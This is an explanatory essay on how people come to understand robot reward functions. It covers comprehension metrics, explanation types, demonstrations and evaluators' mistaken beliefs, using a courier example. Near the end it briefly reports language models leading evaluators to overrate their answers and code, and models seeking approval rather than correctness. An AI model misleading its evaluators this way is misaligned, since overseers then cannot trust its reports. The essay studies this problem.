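Suppose a courier robot gains 20 points for delivering a parcel, loses 1 for each step, and loses another 4 for each muddy square it crosses. The direct route to a customer takes 4 steps and crosses 2 muddy squares, so it earns 20 − 4 − 8 = 8 points. The robot instead takes an 8-step route that avoids the mud, because that route earns 20 − 8 = 12 points.

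### Four ways to mark an answer

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) proposed four tests of whether someone understands a robot's reward. They had in mind people who teach robots, since a teacher who can see what the robot has misunderstood knows what to correct.

In the free description test, people describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions. The researchers list the features each person mentioned and the pairs she ranked, and make the same list for the robot. Her score is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose an observer says the courier wants to deliver the parcel and, less urgently, to stay out of the mud. Her list has three items: parcel, mud, and parcel above mud. The robot's list has six, because it also includes steps and the rankings of steps against parcel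 and mud. She scores 3/6, or 0.5, although everything she said was right.

In the selection test, people choose features from a list that includes some the robot ignores, and give each chosen feature a weight. The scoring is the same. If an observer picks all three real features and ranks them correctly, but adds "avoids grass" at the bottom, her list has ten items, including all six of the robot's, so she scores 0.6. The harmless extra feature lowers her score this much because it also adds three rankings.

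The third test shows people several trajectories and asks which is best, and the score is the share they get right. In the last test, they demonstrate the best trajectory themselves:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξH)) / R(ξ\*)

Here R(ξ\*) is the robot's total reward for the best possible trajectory, and R(ξH) is its total reward for the trajectory the person demonstrated. The difference between them is the regret. People seem to use something close to regret when they compare clips of behaviour. If the observer sends the courier straight through the mud, she scores 1 − (12 − 8)/12 = 0.67.

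This formula has a flaw. Every route that ends in a delivery earns the same 20 points, so they make no difference to which route is best. Without them, the best route is worth −8 and the observer's −12, and the formula gives her 1 − 4/(−8) = 1.5, which is higher than the 1 she would get for a perfect demonstration. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, divided by the gap between the best trajectory and the worst one, ξ−, instead:

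BD = 1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξH)) / (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ−))

Suppose the worst delivery the robot could make in the time allowed takes 16 steps and crosses mud 8 times, for a total of −28. The observer then scores 1 − 4/40 = 0.9, with or without the 20 points. But her score now depends on how badly the robot could do, so the same mistake lowers it less in a yard with more mud.

### Knowing the weights and knowing the route

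The observer may have chosen the muddy route because she thought the robot's reward function penalized steps more than mud. Sanneman and colleagues also used a score based only on how people rank the features. The observer has two of the three pairwise rankings right and one reversed, so her list and the robot's share two of the four different rankings they contain. She scores 0.5 for her ranking and 0.9 for her route.

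Somebody else could rank everything correctly and still choose the same route. If he thinks a muddy square subtracts 1.5 from the reward, he knows that mud is worse than a step, but he calculates that the direct route is worth 13 and the long one 12. He scores 1 for his ranking and 0.9 for his route. The right choice depends on how many steps the robot would walk to avoid a muddy square, which the ranking doesn't show.

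People's actual scores separate in a similar way. In *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, Sanneman and Shah (2023) tested measures like these on people. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) describes the factor analysis that followed, which looked for groups of scores that rise and fall together. It found one group for how well people's features and weights matched the agent's, and another for how well the behaviour they expected matched its actual behaviour. Someone who can describe a robot's reward function may therefore still predict its behaviour poorly.

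Part of this split could come from the form of the questions, since a person who is good at ranking lists will do well on any test that involves ranking. But turning a reward into a plan is also hard in itself, and Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this is why results on the tests of behaviour were less closely related to each other than results on the tests of features.

People may not understand a reward function even when they can see all of it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a study in which people had to pick the reward functions that would lead a program to behave better. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked correctly 65 per cent of the time on average, and 55 per cent of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with human preferences about behaviour, the average rose to 93 per cent. With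 the score, they no longer had to do the hard part, working out how each function would affect behaviour.

### Which explanations help?

Sanneman and Shah sorted explanations of a reward into those that describe its features and those that show behaviour. The table gives an example of each type for the courier.

| Type of explanation | What an observer might see |
|---|---|
| Full reward function | Parcel +20, muddy square −4, step −1 |
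| Some of the features | Parcel +20, muddy square −4 |
| Abstraction | "Deliveries are good and hard going is bad" |
| Example trajectories | The best route and the worst one |
| Summary of behaviour | What the robot does at the squares where a wrong turn costs most |
| Breakdown of expected reward | Straight on: parcel 20, mud −8, steps −4. Going round: parcel 20, mud 0, steps −8 |

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) tested the hypothesis that descriptions of features work better in simple settings and examples of behaviour work better in complex ones. When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and found it more work to understand. But showing them the full reward function was effective whether it was short or long. Abstractions were the next most effective type of explanation, and they also reduced people's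 workload in complex settings. So examples of behaviour did not overtake descriptions as the number of features grew.

The tests may somewhat overstate how well people understand a reward function when the explanation gives it in full. Someone who has just read "parcel +20, muddy square −4, step −1" can rank the features correctly by repeating what she read. Asking people to choose or demonstrate a route is a better test, because the explanation doesn't contain the answer.

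Sanneman also varied how many tasks people had to do while receiving the explanation, and how many agents shared the work. Across these experiments, fuller information about the reward increased people's workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but they had to suit the setting and the person. For example, the idea of "hard going" is useful for planning a courier's day but not for deciding whether to pave the yard. People also gave better ratings to teams with more agents, perhaps because each agent then had a simpler plan.

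People may need more than a breakdown of expected reward to understand an AI system. Sanneman and Shah describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (2019) in which 124 participants predicted the actions of a program playing a simple strategy game and described how it made decisions. Participants saw either saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen the program was attending to, bars showing how much of each type of reward it expected from each action, both, or neither. Only the maps and bars together improved understanding significantly over the control condition, which had neither. With about 31 people in each condition, a modest benefit from the bars alone could easily have gone undetected.

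### How much detail can people use?

An abstraction leaves out information, and Sanneman and colleagues studied which information people can do without. They used the information bottleneck, a mathematical method for finding the summary that keeps the most useful information for a given amount of detail.

Suppose four squares are worth 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1 to a robot. We sort them into groups and draw a map that gives each group its own shade. The map's complexity is the number of bits a square's shade provides about which square it is. This is one bit for two groups of two squares, and two bits for four groups of one. The map's distortion is the average squared error from assuming each square is worth its group's average.

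| How the map groups the squares | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Each square separately | 2 bits | 0 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 1 with −0.8, and 0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.81 |
| All together | 0 bits | 0.82 |

The second map is half as complex as the first and loses almost nothing, but the third, which is as complex as the second, is nearly useless.

In the first experiment, 51 people saw maps like these of a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and 1 to the agent. Some maps grouped the squares by reward and others by something irrelevant, such as the column they were in, so that the researchers could change distortion without changing complexity. The participants ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could from a start to a goal. Then they rated how demanding the task had been. After excluding six people, the researchers fitted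 straight lines to the results:

- Ranking score = 0.35 − 0.92 × distortion
- Path score = 1.02 − 2.19 × distortion
- Workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

At a distortion of 0.2, the path score falls from about 1 to about 0.58. Each extra bit of detail adds about 34 points to the workload, whether or not it is useful. With no distortion, people could draw a nearly perfect path, but their ranking score was only about 0.35, which is another sign that the two kinds of understanding differ. Drawing the path was fairly easy here because the shades appeared on the same grid.

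A second experiment removed this advantage. Its 47 participants saw a map of colours and then had to collect coloured samples from a separate grid, where the reward depended on how blue a colour was. Better maps again improved the rankings, though less strongly (the rank correlations with distortion were −0.47 and −0.40, compared with −0.97 and −0.83 on the two grids in the first experiment). But distortion no longer had a significant effect on the paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people had to carry information from one display to the other, and partly because some people with useless maps guessed the best path by luck.

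### Teaching a reward by example

A robot can also teach people its reward by showing them well-chosen examples of its behavior. The table shows four yards, what the courier does in each, and what an observer could infer if the courier always takes the best route.

| Muddy squares on the direct route | Extra steps to avoid them | What the courier does | What one muddy square must cost |
|---|---|---|---|
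| 2 | 4 | Goes round | At least 2 steps |
| 1 | 6 | Goes through | At most 6 steps |
| 2 | 6 | Goes round | At least 3 steps |
| 2 | 10 | Goes through | At most 5 steps |

The last two examples make the others redundant, so an ideal observer would need only those two, but a human might find them harder to follow. According to Sanneman and Shah, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared demonstrations chosen for an observer who draws every correct inference with demonstrations chosen for one who reasons only approximately, and asked people to identify the agent's best trajectory. The participants were assumed to know already which features mattered, so they had to learn only the weights.

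Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, argues that a demonstration teaches a learner something only if it differs from what that learner expected. For example, the first yard in the table will surprise someone who thinks the courier ignores mud, but not someone who has already seen the third yard.

Lee's method therefore keeps a large set of guesses about what the learner believes. It uses them to predict what she would expect the robot to do, then picks a demonstration that differs enough from her expectation to be useful but not so much that she can't follow it. The method also uses these guesses to measure how hard a test is, by checking how many of them lead to the right answer. Suppose a learner has seen the first two yards and thinks that any cost from 2 to 6 steps for each muddy square is equally likely. If the courier can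 avoid one muddy square by taking 2 extra steps, every cost in this range gives the right answer, which is to go round. If avoiding two muddy squares takes 6 extra steps, only costs above 3 give the right answer. Three quarters of her possible beliefs then lead to the right answer, so the test is harder.

In the user studies, people watched demonstrations and then predicted the agent's path in new settings. The results were mixed in an interesting way:

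- Building up gradually from easy demonstrations to difficult ones made no overall difference in an early study, and people who had no such build-up did better on the hardest tests.
- Choosing demonstrations by what the learner expected helped on hard tests, but a simpler method worked better on easy ones.
- Making consecutive demonstrations look alike, so that the one important difference stood out, helped only on hard tests.
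- People rated the demonstrations with the most information as the least informative.

The last result suggests that people can't always tell when a demonstration should have taught them something. Lee also found that better learning could come with more mental effort, much as fuller explanations did in the other experiments. The latest version of the method adds short tests and feedback between groups of demonstrations to correct its estimate of what the learner has understood.

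In one study, Lee replaced objects like mud with abstract shapes and colours. This makes the task harder than watching a real courier, because learners can't use what they already know, such as that robots get stuck in mud. It also makes the task a better test of what they learned from the behaviour alone.

### Watching with the wrong beliefs

So far the observers knew how the robot's world worked. If they don't, they may misjudge a robot even when they share its aims. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Shaheen, West and Zhang asked 211 people, most of them students, to help plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid holes. Everyone had the same goal, but the researchers told some randomly chosen participants that the ground was stable and told the others that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The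 participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't check what they had been told.

The researchers' model of the task deducts 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, the elf has a one in three chance of slipping on any square next to a hole, so it loses about 33 points on average for each such square. On stable ground, these squares carry no extra penalty. A long detour therefore makes sense only to someone who believes the ground is slippery.

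The participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again. With all three methods, those who thought slipping was more likely steered the elf further from the edges. This belief accounted for a little over half of the instructions' effect when the pictures showed dry grass, and about a third when they showed ice. Some of the rest may come from people simply doing what the warning seemed to suggest. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the link between belief and feedback is less certain than the effect of the instructions.

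A program that assumed these people knew the ground was stable would conclude that they disliked edges. The reverse mistake seems just as likely, though the experiment didn't test it. Someone who wrongly believes there is ice and sees a robot walk along the edge may conclude that the robot doesn't mind falling. In the mazes with notched blocks, observers could avoid this kind of error because they had learned that some people didn't know about the notches. Dandekar and colleagues (2025), cited by Shaheen and colleagues, found that people's preferences between behaviours depend on what they believe the agent can do.

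People can also be wrong about what the agent did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators saw only a video, and sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose that a program should credit such approval to what the evaluator believed she saw:

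Rating = Σ (how strongly she believes a feature is present) × (how much she values it)

If the program is told that she believed the hand was holding the ball, it can learn that she values grasping, even though the hand never grasped the ball. But different values may explain the same ratings. Suppose she rates every clip at 5, and in every clip she believes both that the hand is near the ball and that it is holding it. The program learns only that the two features are worth 5 together. If she then rates a clip at 0 because she can see that the hand is near the ball without holding it, the program can infer that holding is worth 5 and being near is worth nothing. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about the clips vary enough, as in this example, to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Their paper is theoretical, and they accept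 that nobody can model people's beliefs exactly. They show that a more flexible model can replace the exact one, as long as it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from large AI models.

Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with too little time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. Someone who believes a model's code works will naturally suppose that the model was trying to write working code. But a model trying only to win her approval could have produced the same code. She can tell these aims apart only if she can check the code or sees a case where working code and impressive code would differ.

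### From a list of weights to other rewards

Most of these results concern rewards that are weighted sums. Sanneman and Shah restricted their 2021 proposal to linear rewards, and the experiments that followed made rewards more complex by adding features. Lee's method also uses weights, and each demonstration limits the values they can take.

In their 2024 experiments, Sanneman and colleagues went a little further. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, but on one grid the value of a square fell with its distance from the best square. Unless the best square is in a corner, no pair of weights on the row and column numbers can produce this, just as a weight on temperature can't represent a taste for coffee at 60 degrees. One of the colour rewards rose and fell in steps. The participants coped with such rewards, but they saw them displayed as maps with a shade for every square or colour, so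 they could read off the values without working out the rule behind them. And a reward with a separate value for each square is also a weighted sum, with one weight per square.

People who can infer weights could easily fail when they have to infer the rule. Suppose the courier's wheels can take one muddy square with no penalty, but clog at the second, which carries a penalty of 8. In all four yards in the table above, this robot does exactly what the original one does. An observer who assumes a weighted sum will therefore conclude, as before, that each muddy square carries a penalty of between 3 and 5 steps. She will predict that the robot would take 2 extra steps to avoid a single muddy square. Every learner with a weighted sum makes this prediction, which was right for the original robot but is wrong for this one, because it drives straight through.

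Some of the tests would not detect whether a person understands that a reward depends on order. Suppose the courier earns its 20 points only if it gets a signature before it hands over the parcel. An observer who thinks the order doesn't matter can still list both features and rank them correctly. If the signature desk is on the way to the customer, she will also demonstrate the best route. Her mistake shows only when the customer is nearer than the desk, because she then hands over the parcel first and earns nothing. A test of such a reward has to include layouts where the correct order requires a longer route.

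Showing people the full reward function, the most successful explanation, may not work for non-linear or sequential rewards. A linear reward can be shown as a short list of numbers, but an exact statement of an ordered goal may be a formula in temporal logic, which even trained people misread. Callaghan's participants taught a program whose reward had ideal values, but that experiment measured what the program learned, not whether the participants understood its reward.

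Robots that learn from people still often assume linear rewards. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied people teaching a robot arm to carry objects such as a mug of coffee. A teacher may pay attention to the laptop on the table but forget about the person beside it. The robot infers which features she neglected, asks her to compare two movements that differ in those features, and tells her what to look at. In a user study, both the targeted questions and the explanations helped the robot recover the reward people had in mind. In simulations with few questions, the targeted questions alone improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent. The reward is always a weighted sum of features at each moment, added up over the movement. The robot can therefore tell its teacher that it is unsure how much distance from people matters, but it cannot tell her that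 it is unsure whether distance matters only when the mug is full, unless someone has already included "close to a person with a full mug" as a feature.

Lang and Forré keep the weighted sum but let the features describe a whole trajectory. One feature could be "got the signature before handing over the parcel", with a weight of 20. The total would then depend on order without being a sum of separate rewards for each step. The hard part for the observer becomes thinking of the feature rather than finding its weight, and a test that includes a list of features removes that hard part.
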